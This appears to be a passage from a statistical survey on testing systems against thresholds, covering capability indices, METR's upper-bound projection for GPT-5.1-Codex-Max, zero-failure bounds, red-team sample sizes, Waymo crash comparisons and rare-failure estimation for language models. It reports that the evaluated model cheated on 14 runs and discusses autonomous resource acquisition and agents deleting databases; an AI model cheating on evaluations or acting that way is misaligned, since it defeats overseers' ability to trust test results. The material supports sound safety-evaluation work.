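Factories often judge a production process by its capability index, C_pk. This is the distance from the process's average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations, so a higher index is better. A common requirement is 1.33, which puts the nearer limit about four standard deviations from the average. With 32 measured parts, an index near 1.33 has a standard error of about 0.18.

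*Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) examines 18 dimensions, such as lengths or widths, selected from a set of 500, with 32 measurements each. For each dimension, Jiang and Yang drew 2,000 bootstrap replicates of the capability index and took the share that met the requirement of 1.33 as the pass probability. To three decimal places, this probability was 1 for three dimensions and 0 for two. The other 13 had indices between 1.29 and 1.38 and pass probabilities between 0.41 and 0.69. Eight of those 13 pass if the index itself is compared with 1.33, but none would pass if its 95% lower bound had to reach 1.33.

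Dimensions near the limit were deliberately included, but they were also common in the full set. Of the 500 dimensions, 151 had an index within 0.10 (about 0.6 standard errors) of the limit.

A pass probability of 1 can also be misleading. One of the three dimensions with that probability had an index of 1.89 when its measurements were assumed to follow a normal distribution, and the pass probabilities appear to be based on that assumption. Under the skewed distribution that fitted the measurements best, the index was 1.24, which is below the limit.

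The paper's main subject is how errors in the index affect the estimated defect rate. For a centred process with normally distributed parts, the defect rate is the area of the normal distribution beyond z standard deviations on either side, where z = 3C_pk. The percentage change in the defect rate for each 1% change in the spread is approximately

A = zφ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)),

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the proportion below z. At an index of 1.33, A is about 17. For larger errors, it is more accurate to calculate the defect rate again. If the true spread is 10% larger than estimated, z falls from 3.99 to 3.63, and the defect rate rises from about 66 to 287 per million, or a little more than fourfold. If the spread is 10% smaller, the rate falls about sevenfold.

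Jiang and Yang argue that this amplification makes decisions near the limit unstable, but for a centred process it doesn't change the probability of crossing the limit. A higher index always means a lower defect rate, so each replicate stays on the same side of the limit whichever scale the analyst uses. The amplification does matter for the losses. The decision rule above assigns the same loss L to every false clearance, but a process slightly past the limit may do little harm and one further past it may do a lot. If harm rises steeply beyond an AI threshold, the analyst should assign each replicate a loss based on how far above the threshold it is, then average those losses.

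In the paper on approval rules, Jiang and Yang tested the cost rule on 880 dimensions, again with 32 measurements each. The bare comparison accepted 396. The cost rule accepted 355 with a cost ratio of 10 and 320 with a ratio of 50. They describe the changes as concentrated near the limit, but the affected range is wide with so few measurements. With a ratio of 19, a dimension needs an index of about 1.69 to pass.

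They also report that the cost rule reduced total expected cost, by 65% for normally distributed dimensions at a ratio of 20. This isn't independent evidence for the rule, because they calculated the costs from the same probabilities that the rule uses. The rule always picks the action with the lower expected cost under those probabilities, so it couldn't have done worse.

A simulation with skewed data is less encouraging. With a cost ratio of 10, the rule should accept a process exactly at the limit about 9% of the time, but its bootstrap version accepted 91% of samples. The reported costs include those acceptances as errors. If the simulated process really was below the limit, the guard band hardly helped, perhaps because the index was misleading for skewed data.

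*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) adds a learned correction for problems of this kind. But on real data, the correction's training targets come partly from the same summary statistics as its inputs, so they can't independently confirm the corrected probabilities.

### METR's upper estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

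An evaluator can sometimes reach a decision without an exact threshold by showing that even a high estimate of a model's capability is too low to cause concern. METR took this approach in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The report considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to operate independently of humans.

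Both dangers could arise before a model's release, so METR estimated what OpenAI might develop over the next six months. It:

1. drew bootstrap replicates of its time-horizon data, and estimated both the model's time horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models in each one;
2. moved the starting point 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had already had a similarly capable model internally;
3. extended the trend in each replicate to future dates;
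4. took the 97.5th percentile of the replicates for each date.

This joint resampling preserves any correlation between the current horizon and the growth rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a result below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its final bound.

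METR then argued that even 20 hours was below the level of concern. A model with that horizon would still fail more than half the time on longer tasks. Making researchers ten times as fast would require almost complete automation, because checking AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR had also found that AI agents generally do worse in messy real-world settings than on its tests.

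In the cost rule, a 97.5% bound corresponds to a ratio of 39. The gap between 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours adds a second guard band, which allows for the choices METR made in its calculation. One of METR's checks suggests that this second band was narrow. METR had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. When it counted successful cheating as legitimate and removed seven tasks that seemed faulty, its estimate of the current time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval extending to 17.4 hours.

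METR considered this still far from concerning. But 17.4 hours is higher than its upper estimate for April 2026, and six months of growth from there would probably push it past 20 hours. The check shows that the result depended on scoring choices as well as sampling error, but it doesn't overturn METR's conclusion, because counting cheating as success is generous to the model.

METR later put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, close to the 13 hours 25 minutes it had projected as an upper estimate for OpenAI, so the upper estimate was not excessively cautious either. The projection also assumed no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and it relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified.

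### Repeated checks

The 5% error rate of the guarded rule applies to a single test. Suppose a system is exactly on the threshold, and its developer tests it up to ten times on independent sets of tasks, clearing it as soon as it passes once. The chance that it fails all ten tests is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of a false clearance is about 40%. With the bare comparison, it would be 99.9%.

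Tests that share tasks have correlated errors, which lowers the 40% chance of a false clearance. If the errors of each pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 25%. The problem also affects a developer who tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score. If ten different models are all on their thresholds, the developer again has a 40% chance of falsely clearing at least one, even if it tests each model only once.

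The simplest remedy is to decide before testing which result will count. A rerun is still reasonable if the reason for it is unrelated to the score. While evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR learned that a bug might have affected the model and that it should ideally repeat its tests. Except where noted, METR reported only results collected after that warning. Repeating a test because the system narrowly failed is different, since a developer would rarely repeat a narrow pass.

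If the developer wants ten chances, it can split the 5% evenly and allow a 0.5% error rate on each test. The total error rate is then at most 5%, whether or not the errors are correlated. But each test becomes much harder to pass. The invented system would need an estimate below 0.371, and a system whose true value is 0.42 would pass any one test only about 16% of the time.

Combining the results is usually better, but the developer has to wait for all of them. Ten independent tests of equal size reduce the standard error from 0.05 to 0.016, and a system truly at 0.42 would then almost always pass a single guarded comparison. Checking the combined estimate after each test and stopping at the first pass would raise the false clearance rate to about 17%. To keep the rate at 5% over ten checks, the upper bound at each check should be about 2.3 standard errors above the estimate instead of 1.645.

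If a system must pass every test, the rate of false clearances doesn't need correcting for the number of tests. A system above any one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing them all is also at most 5%. But requiring every pass again increases false alarms. A system with a true value of 0.42 on five independent metrics, each with a threshold of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.05, would pass all five guarded tests less than 3% of the time. A developer who requires several passes therefore needs larger tests, or safe systems like this one will almost always fail.

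## Rare failures with few or no observations

When a test finds no failures, every bootstrap replicate has none either, so the share of replicates below any positive threshold is 100%, whether the test had 20 trials or 20,000.

Observing a single failure doesn't help the bootstrap much, because about 37% of replicates leave it out, however long the test was. If a model fails once in 300 trials, those replicates have a failure rate of zero, and the rest have a rate of at least 0.33%. The share of replicates below the limit is therefore about 37% whether the limit is 0.1% or one in a billion.

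### Exact bounds

If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three and works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 0.99%. The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the exact bound to any number of failures. It is the failure rate at which a test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer 5% of the time. For one failure in 300 trials, the bound is 1.57%.

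Solving for n gives the number of trials needed to put the bound at or below a limit:

| Limit | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The developer has to choose a column before testing. Suppose a developer runs 299 trials and, if exactly one fails, adds 174 more to try to pass under the second column. A system exactly at the 1% limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

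Requiring zero failures also causes many false alarms. A system with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail at least once in 299 trials about 26% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. If the test allows one failure in 473 trials, a rate 9 times lower is enough.

The claim that a zero-failure test can support depends on the failure rate being tolerated. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested an evaluation protocol in a simulator and counted how often it wrongly reported a fault in a healthy component. It did so for 0 of 20 components. The upper bound on its false-report rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance they had fixed in advance, so the protocol's output was "SAFETY CONFIRMED". This label covers the protocol's false reports, not failures of an AI model, and Zhu and Chang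 warn that it doesn't mean zero risk. They followed their rule correctly, but a protocol with a 10% false-report rate would also make no false reports in 12% of such tests. With only 20 components, no result could have met a tolerance below 13.9%.

### How the prior decides the answer

The probability that the failure rate is below a limit depends on a prior, and after a test with no failures the prior can matter more than the data. Suppose a model has no failures in 300 trials and the limit is 0.1%. The table compares the bootstrap with three priors that an analyst might choose as neutral. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The log-uniform prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten between one in a million and 100%.

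| Method | Probability of being below 0.1% before the test | After 0 in 300 | After 0 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | none | 100% | 100% |
| Log-uniform prior | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2% | 56% | 98.6% |
| Uniform prior | 0.1% | 26% | 95% |

The answers after 300 trials differ so much because 300 trials without a failure practically rule out a failure rate of 5% but can't distinguish well between much lower rates. A system with a rate of exactly 0.1% would pass such a test 74% of the time, and a system that never fails would always pass. The posterior probability therefore depends mostly on how the prior divided its weight among rates below about 1%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, all three priors give a probability of at least 95%. An analyst who reports a probability after a test with no failures should name the prior and show the result under at least one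 other.

A developer may care more about whether the model will fail during deployment than about its exact failure rate. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next n will also have none is only about 50% under the uniform prior and about 71% under the Jeffreys prior. A widely used model may handle more requests in a day than it did in the whole test.

Analysts who can't justify a full prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, a method used to assess safety-critical software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the analyst states only the beliefs that earlier evidence supports. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the lowest confidence.

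For example, suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, has no other beliefs about it, and wants to know whether it is below 0.1%. In the worst case, the 80% probability is all at 0.01%, the highest rate in that range, and the other 20% is just above 0.1%. After 300 trials without a failure, confidence that the rate is below 0.1% rises from 80% to 84%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730 failure-free trials, fewer than the 2,995 in the earlier table because the assessor started with a strong belief, which would be hard to justify for a new language model.

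*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) found that under some conservative priors, no amount of later failure-free operation can make up for a single failure. In the example above, the worst case after a failure puts the 80% at a failure rate of exactly zero. A system with that rate could not have failed, so the failure rules out that part of the prior, and all the remaining weight is above 0.1%. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a lowest possible failure rate above zero.

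Testing alone cannot, in practice, show that a system meets the strictest limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for critical software often go beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that the 1993 paper grew out of discussions of systems required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. A thousand machines running together would need 340 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

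### How much evidence a clean test provides

A likelihood ratio measures the evidence in a result without requiring a prior. It compares how probable the result is under two failure rates. For n trials with no failures, a higher rate a and a lower rate b, it is

likelihood ratio = ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

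*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-team tests, in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 0.1% against 0.05% is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. Under the decision rule from the previous section, a clean result would justify release only if a false clearance were at most 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

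The two rates differ by a factor of two because, according to Kaur, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Comparing 0.1% with zero would only lower the ratio to 0.59, so the choice of rates isn't the main reason the result is weak.

To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ, the test needs about −ln(τ)/(a − b) trials. Kaur calculates these sample sizes for a clean test, with the lower rate always half of the higher one:

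| Higher harm rate | To halve the odds | To divide the odds by 10 | To divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column shows what a regulator would need if they started from even odds and considered an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as a practical maximum. With that many trials, a test with no failures can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

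Kaur compared eight public test sets with these requirements. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so the sets can give good evidence about harms that occur in 1% of trials but very little about those that occur in 0.01%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time.

Kaur also concludes that with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above 1.33 in 1,000. When the higher rate is above about 2.7 in 1,000, both results are evidence for the lower rate. At a higher rate of 1%, for example, the model would be expected to fail about five times, so a single failure favors the lower rate. When harms are rare, a failure is far more informative than a clean result. If the higher rate is 0.01%, one failure nearly doubles the odds of that rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

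More effective attacks can compensate for a small number of trials. Suppose an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would divide the odds of danger by nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts would give at a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would give less evidence than that one. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, evaluators would have to attack a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the earlier replies.

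The argument has limits, most of which Kaur acknowledges. The harm rates in the comparison of test sets are assumed because few have been measured. The sample sizes apply to roughly independent trials, and adaptive attacks might find rare harms in fewer trials than the formula requires. A clean result puts no bound on harm in real use unless the test prompts resemble real requests. But these problems mostly make a clean result weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies, so they don't undermine the conclusion about rare harms.

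### Why a clean test can't reveal dependence

The bounds above assume independent trials, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. The earlier formula for correlated runs requires the correlation between trials. Analysts normally estimate this correlation by checking whether failures cluster, which they can't do when a test has no failures.

Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, and all of them succeed. If the prompts are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. If the prompts in a family always succeed or fail together, the test has only 52 independent trials, and the bound is 5.6%. Both assumptions are compatible with 520 successes, so the analyst can't use the data to choose between them. With 20 failures, the analyst could see whether they were spread over 20 families or concentrated in two.

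Resampling whole families doesn't solve this, since every family has an observed failure rate of zero. The correlation has to be estimated from outside the test, for example from an older model that failed on some of the same prompts. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. In this example, the bound is about 0.8% with an assumed correlation of 0.1 and about 2% with 0.5. Without outside evidence, an analyst can report the bound for several correlations, including the worst case of 5.6%.

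Some work on conservative Bayesian inference takes the same approach. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for correlation between trials and calculates confidence under the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

Even when a test finds failures, the published figures may not show the dependence between responses to the same prompt. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted failures by prompt. A reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that caused a failure, but can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

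### Failure modes not yet seen

A developer can often fix failures that appear in testing, so the remaining risk comes largely from kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this risk is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 1,000 sessions with a coding agent produced 60 kinds of failure once each, the estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 6%. If a test produces no failures, the estimate is zero, so it also needs an upper bound.

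*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a bound that the developer can check after every session. The previous section showed that ordinary bounds don't allow this.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10% per session. The developer starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure, and by 0.1 after each session with one. If the true chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the developer can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the total does reach 20, the developer can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%. If no new kind of failure appears, this takes 32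 sessions, compared with 29 for a test of fixed length.

The chance of finding a new kind of failure falls as testing continues, since each discovery leaves fewer kinds to find. A gambler who starts betting against new kinds of failure early loses heavily, because even common failures are new at that point. Li and colleagues average over many starting times and bet sizes, so the developer doesn't have to guess when to start betting.

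One method for bounding the chance of seeing a new kind of failure was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. Certifying that the chance of a new kind was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, because the true chance started at around 15% and fell slowly. The bounds held from start to finish in 97.3% of the simulated test sequences, and they were tighter than bounds based on the Good-Turing estimator.

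All 3,045 sessions needed reliable labels. One extension uses a cheaper automatic grader and checks a sample of its verdicts. This reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Whether it saves money depends on how much checking a session costs compared with running one.

If no failure has appeared, the chance of a new kind is the failure rate, so certifying a limit of 0.1% with this method would still take at least about 3,000 sessions. The result also depends on what counts as a new kind. A developer who treats all data loss as one kind will finish sooner than one who separates deleted files from deleted databases. The bound also ignores severity, as Li and colleagues point out. A 10% chance of a new formatting error counts the same as a 10% chance of a new way to destroy a database.

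### Risk over a long campaign

A deployed agent may try a dangerous task many times, so a low chance of success on each attempt can still add up. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts a clean test can cover. It divides a task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order, and the evaluator tests each one from a prepared starting point.

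Their example uses results from Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which two of Google's early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task during a campaign is at most 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the results support that bound for campaigns of up to 169 attempts (an attempt is one try at one milestone). A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10.

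The difference comes from whether the four successes must be consecutive. Forty failures are still plausible at this confidence level if each milestone has a success rate of 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%. An agent that restarts after every failure needs four successes in a row, and any given run of four attempts succeeds with probability 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a run could end at B − 3 places in a campaign of B attempts, so the chance of success is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in any positions. The chance of at least four is about 0.8% in 10 attempts but more than 1% in 11.

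The gap grows as campaigns get longer. For a million attempts and a limit of one in 10,000, certification takes about 1,200 failed test runs if the agent always restarts, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Many real agents can save files and notes, so the second case may be closer to how agents are deployed.

Both calculations assume that the success rate at a milestone never rises above the tested rate, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. It would fail if the agent learned from its failures or if a hidden cause affected every attempt. Suppose 8.8% of campaigns give the agent access to a tool that makes every milestone easy, and the others give it no chance. If each test run starts a fresh campaign, the success rate at every milestone is 8.8%, as in the example.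 But the agent completes the whole task in 8.8% of campaigns rather than 6 in 100,000. Forty failures give no information about this dependence between milestones.

### Comparing two rare rates

Some thresholds are estimated from a reference group, such as the failure rate of an older model or of human workers. Suppose a new system has no failures and the reference group has three in the same number of trials. If both have the same true failure rate, each of the three failures was equally likely to occur in either group. The probability that all three occurred in the reference group is then (1/2)³ = 0.125, so the result is weak evidence that the new system is better. The probability would be 0.0625 with four failures and 0.031 with five, so the reference group must have at least five for the result to fall below the usual 0.05 significance level.

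An analyst who treats the reference rate as exact would expect three failures from the new system and calculate the probability of seeing none as e^(−3), or just under 0.05, so the same data would count as significant. If the reference has m times as many trials and k failures, the correct probability is (m/(m + 1))^k. With ten times as many trials and 30 failures, it is 0.057, so a reference group of that size removes most of the difference between the two calculations.

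The comparison is even harder if the new system is better but not perfect. Kaur estimates that an evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This is about twelve times the 299 needed to bound one model's rate at 1%.

Operators of driverless cars, for example, want to show that their cars crash less often than human drivers do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. It compares crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human crash rates based on state mileage data and police reports. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, airbag deployments or suspected serious injuries. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction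 in suspected serious injuries.

The 85% reduction must be based on very few crashes. Waymo now puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes in its cities at 0.21 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 in 56.7 million miles, and an 85% reduction would leave about two. If the expected number is 12, the probability of two or fewer is about 0.05%, so the evidence of an improvement is strong. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. Given a count of two, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to a reduction of 40% to 98%.

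Sampling error in the human crash rate hardly matters, because human drivers cover so many miles. An independent comparison, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, compares about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones. It found that the driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), is still a preprint.

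Systematic error in the human rate is a bigger concern. Human drivers don't report every crash, and they drive on different roads and at different times than Waymo's cars. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's figure for it, the expected number of crashes would be six, and two or fewer would occur about 6% of the time. An error of that size would make the result inconclusive, and resampling the crash records would not reveal it. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, call for more research on these errors in human benchmarks, especially for minor crashes.

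Waymo has also had several zero-failure results. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, reported no injuries in the first million driverless miles. A summary of the later paper by Kusano and colleagues gives a rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles for humans, and 0.41 for Waymo over 7.14 million miles. The probability of no injuries in the first million miles would be about 6% at the human rate and 66% at Waymo's later rate. The early result was therefore useful evidence, even though its 95% upper bound of 3.0 injury crashes per million miles was slightly above the human rate. It divided the odds that Waymo had the human rate, rather than its own later rate, by about 11.

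The 0.41 is based on just three crashes. A fourth would have changed the reduction from 85% to 80%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a review and analysis of driverless crashes, reports 80% for the same study.

Observing zero failures is stronger evidence of safety when more failures were expected. In Los Angeles, Waymo reports a serious-injury rate of 0.00 per million miles over 67.1 million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.15. A single crash would have given a rate that rounds to 0.01, so there were none, whereas human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.045 per million miles, so the two rates could be equal only if the human rate were overestimated by a factor of more than three. These are Waymo's own figures and have not been peer reviewed, but an error that large seems unlikely.

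ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* also reports no serious or fatal crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over that distance. Drivers no safer than average would have had none about 30% of the time, so the Atlanta result provides almost no evidence about serious crashes. Waymo's statistically significant results in Atlanta are for injuries of any severity and airbag deployments, which are more frequent.

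## Estimating rare failure rates from more frequent events

A developer who can't run enough trials to see a failure can instead measure a more common event and use a model to relate its rate to the failure rate. The common event might be a near miss, the same failure in an altered system, or a high score on a scale of risk. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that if the probability of a behaviour is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instances of it, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

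An estimate made this way can be wrong because the measured events are noisy or because the model connecting them to the rare failures is wrong, and a bootstrap measures only the error from noise.

### Multilevel splitting

Suppose an agent can delete a live database only if it finds a password, then logs in, and then runs a delete command. If 5% of runs find the password, 5% of those log in, and 5% of those delete the database, the failure rate is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. To estimate this rate by multilevel splitting, the developer:

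1. runs the agent 1,000 times and saves the state of each run that finds the password (about 50);
2. starts 1,000 new runs from copies of those states, and saves the ones that log in;
3. starts another 1,000 from copies of the second set, and counts the deletions;
4. multiplies the three shares.

In 3,000 ordinary runs, the developer would have a 69% chance of seeing no deletion. With splitting, if the runs are independent, the relative standard error is about 14% for each share and about 24% for their product. The developer would need about 140,000 ordinary runs to match that by direct counting. The real error with splitting is larger, because runs copied from the same state are correlated. An analyst can measure it by repeating the whole procedure, or by bootstrapping the first 1,000 runs, each together with all its descendants.

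Unlike the milestone tests in the previous section, splitting restarts from states the agent reached by itself, so it relies less on the transport assumption. But it can miss other routes to the failure. If the agent also deleted the database through a misconfigured tool in 1 of 2,000 runs, without needing the password, the true failure rate would be five times the estimate. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 1,000 runs would take this route, and all later runs start after the agent has the password. Bootstrapping would then miss the route too, because it only resamples the observed runs.

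Most language model failures don't have natural steps like these, so the analyst needs a score for how close the model is to failing. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) follow Wu and Hilton in studying a simple event, in which random input makes one chosen token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. The score is the token's logit, the number from which the model computes the token's probability, minus the highest logit of any other token. The event occurs when the score is above zero.

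In each round, Parulekar and Liu's program discards the lowest-scoring cases, replaces them with copies of the others, and randomly changes the copies without letting any score fall below the current level. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so the program changes the model's internal activations instead. The changes follow a distribution that they fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

They tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton had measured the true rates with 4.3 billion random inputs. That many inputs would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so the measured rates for the rarest tokens have a relative standard error of about 48%.

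Two of Wu and Hilton's methods search for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A third method divides activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. It tended to overestimate the probability. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

To compare the methods, Parulekar and Liu needed a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, their scoring rule is

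loss = q^(α − 2) × ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The rule is proper, so an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its best estimate. With α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0, and an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event gives a loss of about 30 with the ε they used. With α = 2, the loss is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate.

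The ranking of the methods depended on α. Splitting did best or tied for best at α = 1.5, but the method that overestimates did better at α = 2. Someone who mainly fears false clearances might therefore prefer the method that overestimates, although its bias is a poor substitute for a guard band because nobody chose the size of the bias.

Repeated runs of splitting on the same token gave fairly similar estimates. Across tokens, however, the methods' errors had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so an interval based on repeated runs would be much too narrow. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst underestimates to the tails of the fitted distribution rather than to a lack of sampling. Some of the activations may also not correspond to any possible input. The test used very small models and inputs made of unrelated tokens, so it provides little evidence about harmful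 answers to real prompts.

### Amplification

Another approach is to alter the model until it fails often, then use those failures to estimate the original model's failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this for models fine-tuned, or trained further, to avoid a failure. Its main example is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, fine-tuned to write comparisons of secret codes that always take the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal part of the secret.

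ALE uses the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each token. For an amplification level α,

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant.

At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0 it is the base model. Positive values move past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one, and should make the failure more common. The failure rate flattens as it approaches 100%, so the analyst looks for the highest α at which the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line. ALE finds this value by measuring how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the base model, which doesn't require labeling failures.

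At the chosen level α*, the analyst labels about 1,000 outputs. Their failure rate P* gives one point on the line, and the same outputs also give its slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failing outputs, of how fast each one's log-probability rises with α. The model's token probabilities are enough to calculate this. With slope s, the estimated failure rate at a lower level β is

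P(β) = P* × exp(−s(α* − β)).

In the main example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or about 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units of α away. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate would be 3.2 failures in 100,000. A slope 10% lower would raise it to 7.2 in 100,000. If the slope also changed steadily by 0.1 per unit of α, the estimate would be wrong by a further factor of about 4.5.

Importance sampling gives a second estimate from the same outputs and doesn't need a straight line. If a failing output is 1,000 times as likely in the amplified model as in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reweighting, but makes failures common by pushing the model's activations in a harmful direction. Sometimes the altered model writes only the start of an answer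 and the original writes the rest. Reweighting works only if the altered model produces the failures that matter in the original.

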